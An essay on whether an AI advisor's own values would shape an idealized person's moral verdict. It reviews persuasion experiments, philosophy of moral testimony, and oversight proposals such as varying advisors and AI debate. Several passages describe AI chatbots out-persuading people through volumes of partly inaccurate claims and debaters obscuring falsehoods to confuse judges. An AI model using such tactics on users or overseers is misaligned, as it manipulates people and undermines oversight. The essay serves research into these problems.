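When the researchers asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, 80% said yes, though only 67% thought the other participants would have. Some of the 80% were no doubt right. But if people could subtract the advice's influence, the judgments they said they would have made without it shouldn't have depended on which advice they received. Those judgments did depend on it, and among people who knew the advice came from ChatGPT, the difference was at least as large as in their actual judgments. So if Fred tells us he would have reached his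 verdict anyway, we shouldn't give this much weight.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for related signs in everyday use. They had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. One category covers users who hand their moral judgments over to the AI, so its values could replace theirs. Severe cases, in which someone does this systematically, made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations.

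The researchers then looked for evidence that the AI had actually led users astray. They found people who regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, and people who had acted on false beliefs it had confirmed, but no cases of distorted value judgments. They point out that such cases may still have occurred. They may be rare, but people who have adopted the AI's values may also see nothing to regret. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms got a thumbs-up more often than average. Builders who tested the AI by whether users approved afterwards would therefore have favored those conversations.

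### Do people respond to the reasons?

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a May 2023 experiment in which the researchers removed the argument from ChatGPT's advice and left the conclusion. They analysed 1,269 people's answers to the bridge problem. The table shows how many thought it right to push the stranger.

| | Advice to push | Advice not to push |
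|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor", with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor", without an argument | 78% | 19% |

People found the advice more plausible when it came with an argument, but it didn't influence them more. The researchers suspect that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma and look for a justification later. Among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rather than a moral advisor gave the advisor less moral authority but rated the same advice as more plausible. Perhaps they credited the argument because they couldn't credit the source. This is only suggestive, since the people who followed ChatGPT may have differed from those who followed the moral advisor. But if this explanation is right, Fred could sincerely say that the arguments had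 convinced him even though he would have agreed without them.

The arguments in these experiments were only a few sentences long, and in their first paper Krügel and colleagues called them "not particularly deep". People may respond more to better ones. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested AI advice on everyday choices between helping others and suiting oneself. In one study, an AI system supported its recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons did, while absurd reasons may have persuaded them less. In another, an AI that had just given poor, irrelevant advice was as persuasive as one that had given good advice. The researchers conclude that people judge each answer separately and accept it if it "seems good enough". This would protect Fred from absurd arguments,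 but a capable advisor wouldn't use them.

Advice can persuade people who don't trust the advisor much. In another study, Landes and colleagues found that participants rated human advisors as more trustworthy than AI advisors but were equally persuaded by both. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 6,896 people in 12 countries, who trusted AI advisors less but still tended to move towards their advice.

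*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found in two studies with 1,925 participants that ChatGPT's advice worked much like an expert's, but not for every decision. Decisions based on negative emotions were especially resistant. If Fred is disgusted by the idea of eating dogs, an advisor may find it harder to change his view on eating dogs than his view on eating beef. His resistance would keep the verdict his own, but it wouldn't show that the verdict was right.

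### Quantity and accuracy

The experiments on political persuasion used real conversations and measured how much people's views changed. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. Telling the chatbots to provide a lot of facts and evidence worked best, making them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade. It also made some of them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under the other strategies and 62% under this one.

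Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters, in 18,978 conversations. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but AI still shifted opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale of agreement. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had since had extra coaching.

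The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also seemed largely unable to tell when claims were inaccurate, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention several possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little weight, which would be a sensible response to evidence if the claims were true. Or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular listener, in which case the AI is in effect searching for that argument during the conversation. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without judging the arguments themselves. The data don't show which explanation is right, so we can't tell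 from them how much of the effect came from good reasons.

Most of the effect also wore off. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This suggests that one conversation seldom replaces a person's values. But an extrapolation could include thousands of conversations, and nobody has tested whether the effects build up. If the AI recorded Fred's verdict straight after a conversation, the verdict would also reflect the effect at its strongest.

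### Would an idealized person be harder to persuade?

All these participants were ordinary people who spent a few minutes on a trolley problem, or about a quarter of an hour discussing a policy with a stranger. Unlike them, the idealized Fred would already know the facts, so false claims wouldn't fool him. He could also think as fast as the AI, so it couldn't overwhelm him with 37 claims before he had considered the first. If the AI persuaded people mainly by the speed and volume of its claims, it might lose much of its advantage with him.

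But his advisor would be far stronger too. Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving chatbots information about the person they were talking to added less than half a point of persuasion on average, but the chatbots had little more than the person's opinion, their reasons for it and some facts such as age and party. An AI with a complete model of Fred would know far more about him. And if he knows all the facts, the remaining arguments are mostly about values, where he can't detect mistakes by checking the facts.

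Better judgment helps in the example of the 1,000 arguments. Suppose the idealized Fred notices nine in ten of the flawed arguments, so that only 10 still look sound to him. In the worst row of the table, 2 of those 10 would change his mind, along with 9 sound arguments, and the chance that an effective argument is flawed falls from 69% to 18%. But even the idealized Fred couldn't see the remaining flaws, and the builders, who lack his advantages, are unlikely to see them either.

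## Can it be right to take moral conclusions on trust?

No rule about facts or arguments fully protects Fred from his advisor, but he may not always need protection. If the advisor is honest and usually right about morality, Fred might do better to believe it than to work everything out himself, just as most of us do better to believe a doctor. Philosophers disagree about whether adults should rely on moral testimony, which is someone's word that an evaluative claim is true, offered as a reason to believe it.

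### Reasons to defer

Nick Bostrom makes a general argument for deference in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014). As EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarises it, a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so humanity should defer to it whenever feasible. This is only a rule of thumb, but it covers morality too, and our moral record gives us little reason to exempt it. In an example from Arbital, the ancient Greeks ask a superintelligence to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle. We would want the superintelligence to tell them they were wrong, and people a million years from now may want it to correct us too.

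The argument assumes that the superintelligence's moral beliefs are more accurate than ours. But a superintelligence, like Elga's forecaster, could have good information and still judge badly.

Arbital gives Fred a more specific reason to believe a trustworthy AI that tells him he would come to reject eating cows. On its theory, the AI is reporting the result of extrapolating him, and that result determines whether eating cows is right or wrong for him. Fred can't work out the result, because he doesn't know his own mind well enough and lacks the computing power, but an AI with a good model of his mind could approximate it. He can believe the AI for the same reason he believes a calculator about a sum he can't do in his head.

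*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) points out that people rely on moral testimony whenever they take a friend's moral advice. In one example, a couple whose families are both paying towards their wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer family for more. They may know exactly how the parents would react and still be unsure whether the request is fair, so they want a moral judgment from their friend. In another, a journalist wonders whether not telling her family about a dangerous trip would amount to lying. There seems to be nothing wrong with asking a friend for such a judgment.

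Sliwa gives two reasons why a friend's judgment may be better than one's own. One is bias. The couple will have to pay for whatever their parents don't cover, so it suits them to think the request is fair, and they can know this without knowing how far to correct for it. The other is skill. Some people are better than others at seeing that an email is rude or that an arrangement is unfair, just as experienced doctors are better at reading X-rays. Hills's *Moral Testimony* (2013) repeats Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but often fails to recognise it. Jones thinks he should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist, even when he couldn't see why.

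Fred likes beef, so it suits him to think that cows don't matter much. If he keeps thinking about it, he may only find better excuses. Sliwa warns that people who keep deliberating after taking advice may rationalize it away. A superintelligent advisor doesn't eat, so it doesn't have Fred's reason to favour beef, though it may have biases of its own.

Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, argues that, other things being equal, we have a moral duty to minimise the risk that we do wrong. Deferring to someone who is more likely to be right can reduce this risk, so it is sometimes admirable and even required. In an invented example, a slaughterhouse inspector has to decide 100 times a year whether to stop the line. On her own she would get 30 of these decisions wrong, while a more experienced colleague would get 10 wrong. If she ignores her colleague because she thinks people should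 make up their own minds, she makes 20 extra mistakes a year, and many of them cause cattle to suffer.

Enoch's argument is about people who have to act. The idealized Fred only gives a verdict, and the AI acts on it, so the builders, not Fred, risk doing wrong. If they know the AI judges better than Fred, Enoch's argument implies that they should rely on the AI rather than have Fred repeat its conclusion.

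### Unavailable or unusable

Despite these arguments, many people find something odd about moral deference. In an example from *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, Luc asks a woman he regards as a geography expert where Tartu is, and he believes her when she says it is in Estonia. Nobody thinks he should have worked it out for himself. But if Fred gave up beef and could give no reason except that someone had told him eating it was wrong, many of us would feel that he should have thought about the question himself. McGrath (2009) examines this reaction in *The puzzle of pure moral deference*. Deference is pure when someone defers about the moral question itself, and not only about facts that bear on it.

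In *What is Wrong with Moral Testimony?* (2007), Robert Hopkins distinguishes two explanations of what could be wrong with taking moral conclusions on trust. Moral knowledge may be unavailable through testimony, in which case Fred learns nothing about right and wrong when the advisor tells him its conclusion. Or the knowledge may be available but unusable, because some further rule forbids people to form their moral views this way. Similarly, a pupil who copies an answer from the back of the textbook may know that it is correct but has still broken the rules of the exercise.

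If moral knowledge is unavailable through testimony, the advisor's word gives us little reason to think Fred's verdict is true. If it is only unusable, his verdict may well be true, and he may even know that it is, but he hasn't reached it in the way a person should. Hopkins rejects five accounts on which the knowledge is unavailable. He thinks the best case against moral testimony is that we must grasp for ourselves the moral reasons behind our views, but he leaves open whether we really must.

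But on some questions, an advisor's word may be worth little simply because other advisors disagree. Sliwa discusses an example from Hills in which Eleanor, who enjoys meat, asks a friend whether it is wrong to eat it. The friend says yes, and Eleanor believes her. Sliwa thinks the problem is that the question is controversial. Eleanor has other friends who are just as sensible and think the opposite, and she would have believed one of them if she had asked them instead. This is half of a swap test, and it does count against relying on the verdict. The same problem arises outside morality, such as when experts disagree about whether someone's painting is a Monet. Fred would face it too if he knew that two equally well-informed superintelligences disagreed about cows.

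*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* gives the related explanation that deferring about morality seems suspicious because it usually means deferring to someone who is no better placed to judge than we are. If that is the only reason, we should be less suspicious of deferring to an advisor that is a better judge. But Fred would first have to know that it was a better judge, which is very hard to check for contested moral questions.

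### Understanding why

Hills has developed the best-known account of what testimony leaves out. She says that to understand why a moral claim is true, a person must be able to follow someone else's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They must also be able to draw the conclusion from the reasons and give the reasons for the conclusion, both in this case and in similar ones.

If the advisor only tells Fred that eating cows is wrong, Fred knows not to order steak. But he can't say what makes it wrong, so he will have to ask again about hens and oysters. Hills compares moral understanding to knowing how to do something. People seldom gain it by being told conclusions, just as they seldom learn to swim from an explanation, because both take practice.

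According to Hills, this understanding matters partly because it helps us judge other cases correctly. It also gives our actions moral worth, which they have when we do the right thing for the right reasons. She considers a shopkeeper who gives customers the correct change only because someone told him it was right. He may have good motives, but she thinks his action lacks moral worth because he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right.

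Neither point shows that Fred's verdict about cows is false, since the advisor can be right even if Fred can't explain why. Moral worth hardly matters here, because nobody extrapolates Fred in order to give him moral credit. But understanding does affect whether the verdict is his own. If he gives up beef because cattle are afraid and he can't bear to frighten an animal, the verdict depends on something he cares about, whereas he could give it up on the advisor's word without caring about cattle at all.

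The builders couldn't use these abilities to check the advisor. By Hills's definition, a person can understand why something is true only if it is true. But an advisor that wrongly put cows at 10 could train Fred until he explained fluently why cows hardly matter and applied the same explanation to hens. Fred would then seem to have all the abilities on Hills's list even though his conclusions were wrong.

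Hills also allows more room for deference than her early work suggests. In 2009 she wrote that adults who can think about moral questions for themselves have strong reasons to do so, and that refusing is "unacceptable". In her 2013 survey, she compares people who lack moral understanding to people who can't drink in moderation. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one may do better not to start. Similarly, some people should practise making moral judgments, while others should find someone reliable and do as they are told. She concludes that trusting moral testimony is usually less than ideal but sometimes acceptable.

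A practice can be less than ideal and still be the best one available. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, suggests that if learning a moral fact without deferring would be a substantial burden, perhaps we should almost always defer. Learning the fact some other way could still have been better. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives us knowledge without understanding, but questions whether we would understand more if we disregarded it. After all, a student who hears that a theorem is true can still look for the proof, and won't waste time trying to refute it.

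*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* goes further and argues that testimony can give people moral understanding if it is cooperative rather than deferential. Fred's advisor could explain its reasons and help him grasp them. But it would then be arguing with him again, and the builders would have to tell whether it was teaching him or only persuading him.

### Doing right without caring about cows

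Howell imagines an app called Google Morals that answers any moral question. He accepts that its users could gain moral knowledge and do the right thing, but worries that their characters might still fall short. As Hills explains Howell's view, a virtuous person's beliefs, feelings and motives fit together. Someone who learns from testimony that they should give money to the needy may feel nothing about it and not want to give any. Hills replies that the feelings could follow later, and that people can also fail to care about moral claims they find obvious.

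Enoch, who defends moral deference, also uses feelings to explain why it seems odd. The emotions that go with moral judgment are usually about particular good or bad things. For example, people pity a frightened animal or feel angry at someone who hits it. Someone who defers may have only a wish to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be.

Fred's wish to do right is compatible with any advice. He will spare cows if his advisor puts them at 90 and eat them if it puts them at 10, and either way he will be trying to do right. His wish contributes something to the verdict, because without it he would have ignored the advice. But nearly everyone could contribute the same wish, and it doesn't help settle what to do about cows. The verdict may be true, but we learn almost nothing about Fred in particular from it.

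Philosophers haven't agreed on any of these explanations. In *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, Fileva (2022) accepts a moderate form of pessimism about moral testimony but argues that the main accounts of what is wrong with it fail. Sliwa thinks there is nothing to explain once we set aside a few distracting features of the examples, such as ignorance of something obvious. In one example, Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. It is disturbing that he has to ask, but since he doesn't know the answer, phoning is much better than guessing.

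### If moral truth doesn't depend on us

Whether Fred should believe the advisor also depends on what makes moral claims true. Moral realists think at least some of them are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Sliwa quotes a later argument from McGrath that if there are deep and unobvious moral facts, we should expect some people to be better placed than others to discover them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring about geography. McGrath offers this as a puzzle for realists, since it does seem stranger. But if the realists are right anyway, testimony can give Fred moral knowledge. If the correct level of concern for cows is 90, an advisor that knows this can tell him, and he gets the right answer by agreeing.

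Realists should also read the swap test differently. In the averaging model, people who began far apart ended close together if they had the same advisor. If there is a correct number, good teaching should bring people together like this, just as two people who disagree about a room's temperature should agree after looking at a thermometer. But an advisor at 10 would have brought the same two people together around the wrong number, so the verdict can follow the truth, as a realist wants, only if the advisor does.

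Realists also disagree about whether Fred could find the truth without help. Some think that anyone who knew enough and thought clearly for long enough would find it. If so, the advisor's conclusions would save him time and perhaps some mistakes. Others think that a callous man could know every non-moral fact about cattle, reason perfectly for a thousand years and never see that their pain matters. Testimony might be the only way he could learn it. Sliwa would tell him to accept that testimony. She compares people who can't see basic moral truths to people with severe colour blindness, who can rely on almost anyone to tell them what colour something is. But if a realist doubts that Fred's own reflection would lead him to the truth, there is less reason to ask what he would want after reflecting.

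### If the person's response makes things valuable

Other philosophers think that things are valuable because of how people respond to them. Joe Carlsmith defines "idealizing subjectivism" as the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, that person would value it after some kind of improvement, such as learning all the relevant facts. The word "because" separates this view from realism. A realist could agree that a fully informed Fred would value the right things, but would explain this by saying that he had discovered what they were.

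On this view, nothing is valuable for Fred independently of his response, so even an advisor much cleverer than he is can only learn what is valuable for him by predicting how he will respond. The only conclusion it can truthfully report is therefore the one he would reach if he never heard the report. If it gives him its own view of cows instead, it tells him about itself rather than about what is valuable for him.

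Fred may still have good reason to defer to a prediction. Hills notes that some simple non-realist theories easily explain why we shouldn't trust moral testimony. If a moral judgment only expresses the speaker's own attitude, other people seem to have no reason to adopt it. But an AI with a complete model of Fred could know his attitudes better than he does, much as a doctor could know that Lonnie was dehydrated when Lonnie couldn't tell. Fred could then sensibly believe the AI about what he would come to want.

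This happens in Arbital's cow example, since on this point Arbital's theory belongs with idealizing subjectivism. But the example supports telling only the present Fred. Telling the idealized Fred while he is still deciding would restart the forecasting loop.

### Why improve the person at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch raises a problem for the view that a person's improved responses determine what is valuable. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to ask someone who has an accurate watch and can see it clearly, because their answer is more likely to be right. But if a person's responses create value, there is no independent fact for the improved responses to match, so it is unclear why anyone should prefer them to the responses the person has now.

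Even a subjectivist can partly answer Enoch, because there are still things for Fred to get right. As with the diamond, correcting his factual beliefs helps him get what he already wants. More time to think may help in a similar way, by letting him find out what his principles imply and whether they conflict. But extrapolation is also supposed to settle which of Fred's conflicting desires should win, and it is less clear what would make one answer to that question more accurate than another.

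Enoch's question is useful to builders as well as philosophers, because builders can ask what each thing they plan to give the idealized Fred would help him get right. A fact about cattle helps him form correct beliefs about cattle. If moral truth is independent of him, the advisor's moral conclusion can help him get morality right, just as a better watch can help him get the time right. If moral truth depends on his own response, the conclusion can only push that response towards the advisor's.

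Carlsmith describes a further problem for anyone who always looks elsewhere for the answer. If a fully informed person believes that the good is whatever they would think good with full information, they can only find out what is good by asking what they themselves think, which is the question they were trying to settle. He suggests that at some point people have to make a choice that creates their values, without trying to match any standard. An advisor could end this circular reasoning for the idealized Fred by telling him what to think, but the advisor would then have made the choice that was supposed to be Fred's.

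Carlsmith also thinks that people may refuse to follow their idealized selves. One of his friends was distressed that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that his friend could reject those values, since what he would become under certain conditions is just another fact for him to respond to. The same goes for Fred when he hears that his idealized self would give up beef. He may find the report a good reason to reconsider, but he still has to decide how much it matters to him.

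Builders are unlikely to know whether the realists or the subjectivists are right. If they let the advisor give its conclusions to the idealized Fred and subjectivism is true, they lose what they were trying to find out. If they withhold its conclusions and realism is true, Fred may miss an important moral truth, but the builders can still ask the advisor for its opinion themselves. Withholding the conclusions therefore looks safer, at least if the builders are free to consider the advisor's opinion separately from Fred's.

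### People who want to defer

So far we have assumed that Fred would prefer to judge for himself, but some people wouldn't. Ruth, for example, is a religious woman who believes that a being wiser than any human knows how people should live. She wants to follow its guidance even when she can't see the reasons for it. If builders forbade the idealized Ruth to defer to anyone, they would override one of her deepest values because they happened to prize independent thought.

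Ruth's verdict about cows may not be captured, even though it would closely follow her advisor's values, because the decision to accept the advisor's view is her own. The swap test should cover everything she cares about, including whom she wants to follow. If we keep the same advisor but replace Ruth with someone who dislikes taking orders, the verdict may change a great deal.

The builders would still need to know exactly what Ruth wants. She may want to follow God, and an AI that a company trained isn't God, however intelligent it is. If she mistook it for God, a sound extrapolation would first correct that mistake. She may also want guidance only on some questions. For example, she might ask a religious authority what she may do on a holy day but be offended if it told her whom to marry.

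A wish to defer can also rest on a mistake. Sliwa describes Maria, a timid woman who takes her failures as proof that she is stupid and puts her successes down to luck. One day she gives up and lets her husband make all her moral decisions. Sliwa thinks Maria has given up as an agent, and that it would be just as troubling if she deferred to him about what to wear. If Maria saw her record fairly, she might well want to decide for herself again. An extrapolation should therefore correct her low opinion of herself before it acts on her wish to defer.

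Now suppose that Fred starts out wanting to judge for himself. For months, the advisor shows him that his moral intuitions often conflict and that his opinions of cows suit his taste for beef. Everything it says is true. By the end he is tired of being confused and asks the advisor just to tell him the answers. He and Ruth now both sincerely want to defer. Ruth wanted to before the advisor said anything to her, so its values can't have produced her wish, but the advisor may have produced Fred's. To find out, the AI could predict what Fred would have wanted after the same months with a different advisor, or with none. If he would have ended up wanting to defer to whichever advisor he had, his wish gives us no reason to favour this one.

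But a wish to defer isn't always suspect just because it came later. In another of Sliwa's examples, Anna can't always tell whether her own emails are rude, so she relies on a friend who can. She could have learned from experience that her friend is a better judge, perhaps by noticing which emails caused offence. Her trust would then be based on evidence, and she would trust her friend less if the friend were often wrong. Fred has no comparable way to check the advisor's view of cows.

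The advisor's defenders can answer that nobody consents to their upbringing either. Ruth's parents took her to services before she could talk, and Fred's family served him beef before he knew it came from cows. If a value counts as someone's own only when they agreed to acquire it, hardly anyone has values of their own for the builders to extrapolate.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks consent separates upbringing from advice. But the two also differ because Ruth's upbringing helped make the person the AI is asking about, while the advisor changes her as the AI tries to find the answer. Similarly, a pollster has to accept that parents and newspapers have influenced the voters, but if he argues with each voter before recording their opinion, he is no longer finding out what they thought when he arrived.

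Despite that difference, a cruel childhood can distort someone's values more than a patient advisor would, and the adult may welcome help. For a realist, parents and advisors are two sources of moral belief, and we should prefer whichever is more reliable. Timing matters more to a subjectivist, who has only the person's existing values to start from.

Those values may not be much of a start. Suppose a woman's parents belonged to a sect and taught her to obey its leader in everything. She wanted to defer to him long before she had an AI advisor. The AI can tell her that his miracles were tricks and that he spent the sect's money on himself, and she may then stop wanting to obey him. But if obedience was most of what she learned to value, she won't learn from these facts what to value instead. She will need time, books and other people to form much of an opinion about how to live, and the AI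 will have to choose the books and the people.

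## What could keep the advisor's values out of the verdict?

Whoever chooses an idealized person's books and companions will influence what she concludes. Builders can still try to limit that influence, and an obvious starting point is what a person thinks before anyone has advised them.

### Recording the person's standards first

Before the advisor speaks to Fred, the AI could record Fred's standards, such as which kinds of argument he considers fair and whom he would trust. The advisor then proposes one small piece of advice. The AI predicts the slightly different Fred who would result from hearing it, and describes him to the current Fred, who hasn't heard the advice. If the current Fred would trust this successor to judge the next piece, the successor replaces him. Otherwise the AI discards the proposed advice and tries something else.

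This rule would have helped Fred against the advisor that changed his standards using only examples about people. The AI would have had to show him the change beforehand, including its effect on his opinion of cows, and he could have refused it.

But he might refuse too much. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses mathematical models to study AIs whose actions can change what people want. In one example, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user called Charlie and sticks to them. If Charlie starts out approving of his own unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot encourages them, even if he would have come to question them later. The researchers call this lock-in. An extrapolation that let Fred's first standards veto any change could lock in his worst opinions too.

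An advisor can also change Fred's values a lot through small steps. Suppose each Fred accepts any successor whose concern for cows is within 5 points of his own. (These figures are again invented.) An advisor at 90 can take him from 20 to 90 in 14 steps, and every Fred along the way approves of the next one. An advisor at 10 can take him from 20 to 10 in two steps. If the original Fred keeps a veto and applies the same 5-point rule to all his successors, none of them can leave the range from 15 to 25. This protects him from both advisors, but he also learns almost nothing from them.

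Yudkowsky would have the AI track how far each version has moved from the original. Fred could limit that distance in advance to, say, 30 points. The advisor at 90 could then bring him only to 50 and the advisor at 10 could bring him to 10, so swapping them would move his verdict by 40 points instead of 80. But choosing a sensible limit is hard without an opinion about how wrong Fred is to begin with, and an AI that supplied this opinion would be advising him again.

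### Handing over judgment a day at a time

Christiano, Cotra and Xu's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) is about getting an AI to tell people honestly what it knows. In an appendix, they suppose that someone has managed this and ask how it could help a person guide a powerful AI. They sketch a way for people to hand over judgment gradually.

Fred would look at the people in all the futures the AI is considering and pick the one he would most trust to decide next. By default, this is himself tomorrow. He compares the candidates on ordinary grounds, so if one of tomorrow's Freds has eaten and another has missed a meal, he probably picks the one who has eaten. That Fred picks his own successor, and so on for a long time. Anyone in the chain may choose another person instead of their future self, or even a machine, if they think it would judge more wisely. The AI then chooses the action it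 predicts the last member of the chain would like best.

The AI can leave the moral conclusions to people. It answers questions about what happens to them, and they decide whom to trust. It doesn't need to forecast their final verdict in detail, because it mainly has to keep them safe and acquire resources they can use once they have worked out what they want. Until then, it does "the basics" according to their present moral views. The drawback is that if cows matter a great deal, slaughterhouses will go on killing them while people think about it.

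Christiano and colleagues admit that small errors at each step could make the process go badly wrong. They reply that people already live this way, since each day's choices affect who will be making tomorrow's. The comparison is fair, but the AI also chooses what happens to Fred in the meantime. He could spend the day with a clever manipulator and still be well fed and cheerful that evening, and the Fred who checked on him wouldn't notice anything wrong.

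### Varying the advisor

The same report suggests a way to handle manipulation that nobody can see. In its example, someone watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to have more paperclips. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes himself to making them. He can't find the mistake by examining his own reasoning. But beforehand he would have been just as happy to watch any of many other advertisements, and almost all the versions of him who watched those think the paperclips are a bad idea. The AI can therefore discount the version who disagrees with them, without understanding how the advertisement worked.

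An extrapolation could do the same with advisors. The AI would run it many times, varying the advisors and the order in which they present the facts, and act only on conclusions that hold across the runs. In an earlier example, Fred heard the same 20 facts in four orders, and his concern for cows ended anywhere from 9.8 to 89.5. An AI that ran all four would learn that Fred cares at least a little about cows whatever the order. This might justify stopping people from torturing cattle for fun, but not closing the slaughterhouses.

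Varying the advisor also repairs Yudkowsky's precaution of stopping when the results are too far apart. A single advisor could defeat that precaution. If Fred defers fully, runs with advisors at 90 and 10 will end at 90 and 10, and the AI will detect the spread.

The AI then needs a rule for acting on mixed results. It could use Yudkowsky's idea that spread and distance should weaken "do this" faster than "don't". He would require less agreement to rule out a narrow slice of the possible futures than to steer people into one. Suppose the AI needs 90 of 100 Freds to agree before it steers people anywhere, but only 30 before it rules out something narrow. It would stop a plan to exterminate cattle if 40 objected, but it wouldn't end beef farming because 40 wanted it to. An advisor that had captured those 40 runs could block an unusual project but couldn't change what the whole world eats. It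 might try to present the end of beef farming as a warning, "Don't kill cattle", but this would rule out most of the futures people now expect, which isn't a narrow slice.

Before he finished the document, Yudkowsky moved this rule from the starting procedure to a list of features people might want in the world afterwards, because a high bar for "do this" would also make it hard to correct the programmers' first attempt. Builders who put the rule back to limit capture would have to accept some of that difficulty.

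A low bar for warnings makes false warnings easier to produce. For a related problem, Christiano and colleagues would train many different "reporters", parts of an AI that answer questions about what it knows, and take seriously any report of tampering with the sensors. They add that this stops working if anyone has trained a reporter to say frightening things. Similarly, an advisor that disapproved of dancing would need to persuade only 30 Freds to get a dance banned.

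The majority can also be wrong. Christiano and colleagues imagine people breathing slightly different atmospheres, most of which slowly drive them mad. If the AI favored the conclusion that most versions of a person reached, it would favor a mad one. They suggest giving extra weight to conditions like those people have adapted to. Good advisors may be similarly rare among possible advisors. If only one in a hundred can explain what a fish feels, a rule that keeps only the common conclusions will discard what the person learned from that explanation.

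Whoever chooses the advisors could also keep choosing until the results looked right. Yudkowsky saw a similar temptation in trying out different definitions of what humanity wants. He would let a program search for a definition that gave a coherent answer, provided it tried only a few and selected only for coherence. He calls it gerrymandering to search through workable definitions for one that suits the programmer. He would allow programmers about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future.

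### When the advisors share a mistake

A hundred advisors from one company may have learned from the same data and ended up with the same blind spot. Suppose each advisor gets 95% of yes-or-no moral questions right, and their individual mistakes are unrelated. Suppose also that their common training has a 5% chance of making all of them wrong on any given question. The table shows how likely a unanimous answer is to be right.

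| Advisors, all agreeing | No shared mistakes | 5% chance of a shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 92% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 10% |

Asking ten advisors is hardly better than asking one if they can all make the same mistake. The surprising result in the last row makes sense because a hundred advisors who each make a mistake one time in 20 should nearly always include a few who get the answer wrong. If none of them disagrees, the likeliest explanation is that something has affected them all. This reasoning is too pessimistic for easy questions, on which even careless advisors agree because the answer is obvious. But on a hard question such as how much cows matter, builders couldn't tell from the agreement alone whether the advisors had found the truth or inherited the same bias.

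Training advisors to have different values would make their agreement more informative. If advisors who began at 90 and at 10 lead Fred to the same conclusion, neither one's view of cows is likely to explain it. But the builders can vary only the values they think of varying. If everyone on the project assumes that insects don't matter, they may never think to include an advisor who disagrees.

### Letting the advisors argue

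The advisors could also argue in front of Fred, so that each has a reason to expose the other's tricks. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to supervise capable AIs. Two AIs give opposing answers to a question and take turns criticising each other, and a human judge picks the winner. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. In a small test, a program tried to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose the pixels.

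Later experiments suggest that debate helps most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker AI models to judge stronger ones. The judges were more accurate with debate than with a single advisor that might be arguing for the wrong answer. Debate also clearly helped, compared with letting the judge answer alone, on questions about a text that only the debaters could read, but results on other tasks were mixed. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that people who already had strong opinions about COVID-19 and climate change judged factual claims somewhat more accurately after hearing two AIs argue than after talking to one.

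The researchers could score the judges because all these questions had known answers. Debate could therefore help Fred find out whether cattle dread slaughter. But we can't infer that it would help him decide how much their dread matters, because that question has no agreed answer to score him against and perhaps no hidden fact for a debater to reveal.

The averaging model shows what can happen if Fred responds only to the advisors' opinions. Suppose that in each round he hears from the advisor at 90 and then from the one at 10, moving a fifth of the way towards each. After ten rounds he is at about 45 if he started at 20, and about 46 if he started at 80. The debate has kept him away from both extremes, but his own starting view hardly matters. If we replace the advisor at 10 with one at 50, he ends near 68. So the verdict still depends on the advisors' values, with two advisors instead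 of one. Debate can do better than this only if Fred responds to the quality of the arguments.

A debater can split a false claim into so many steps that neither the opponent nor the judge can find the faulty one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, design a form of debate in which an honest debater can win without vastly more computing power than a dishonest one, but their proof depends on assumptions about the argument's structure. A losing debater may also settle for confusing the judge. Christiano and colleagues think a sufficiently sophisticated AI might be able to make a person uncertain about almost anything.

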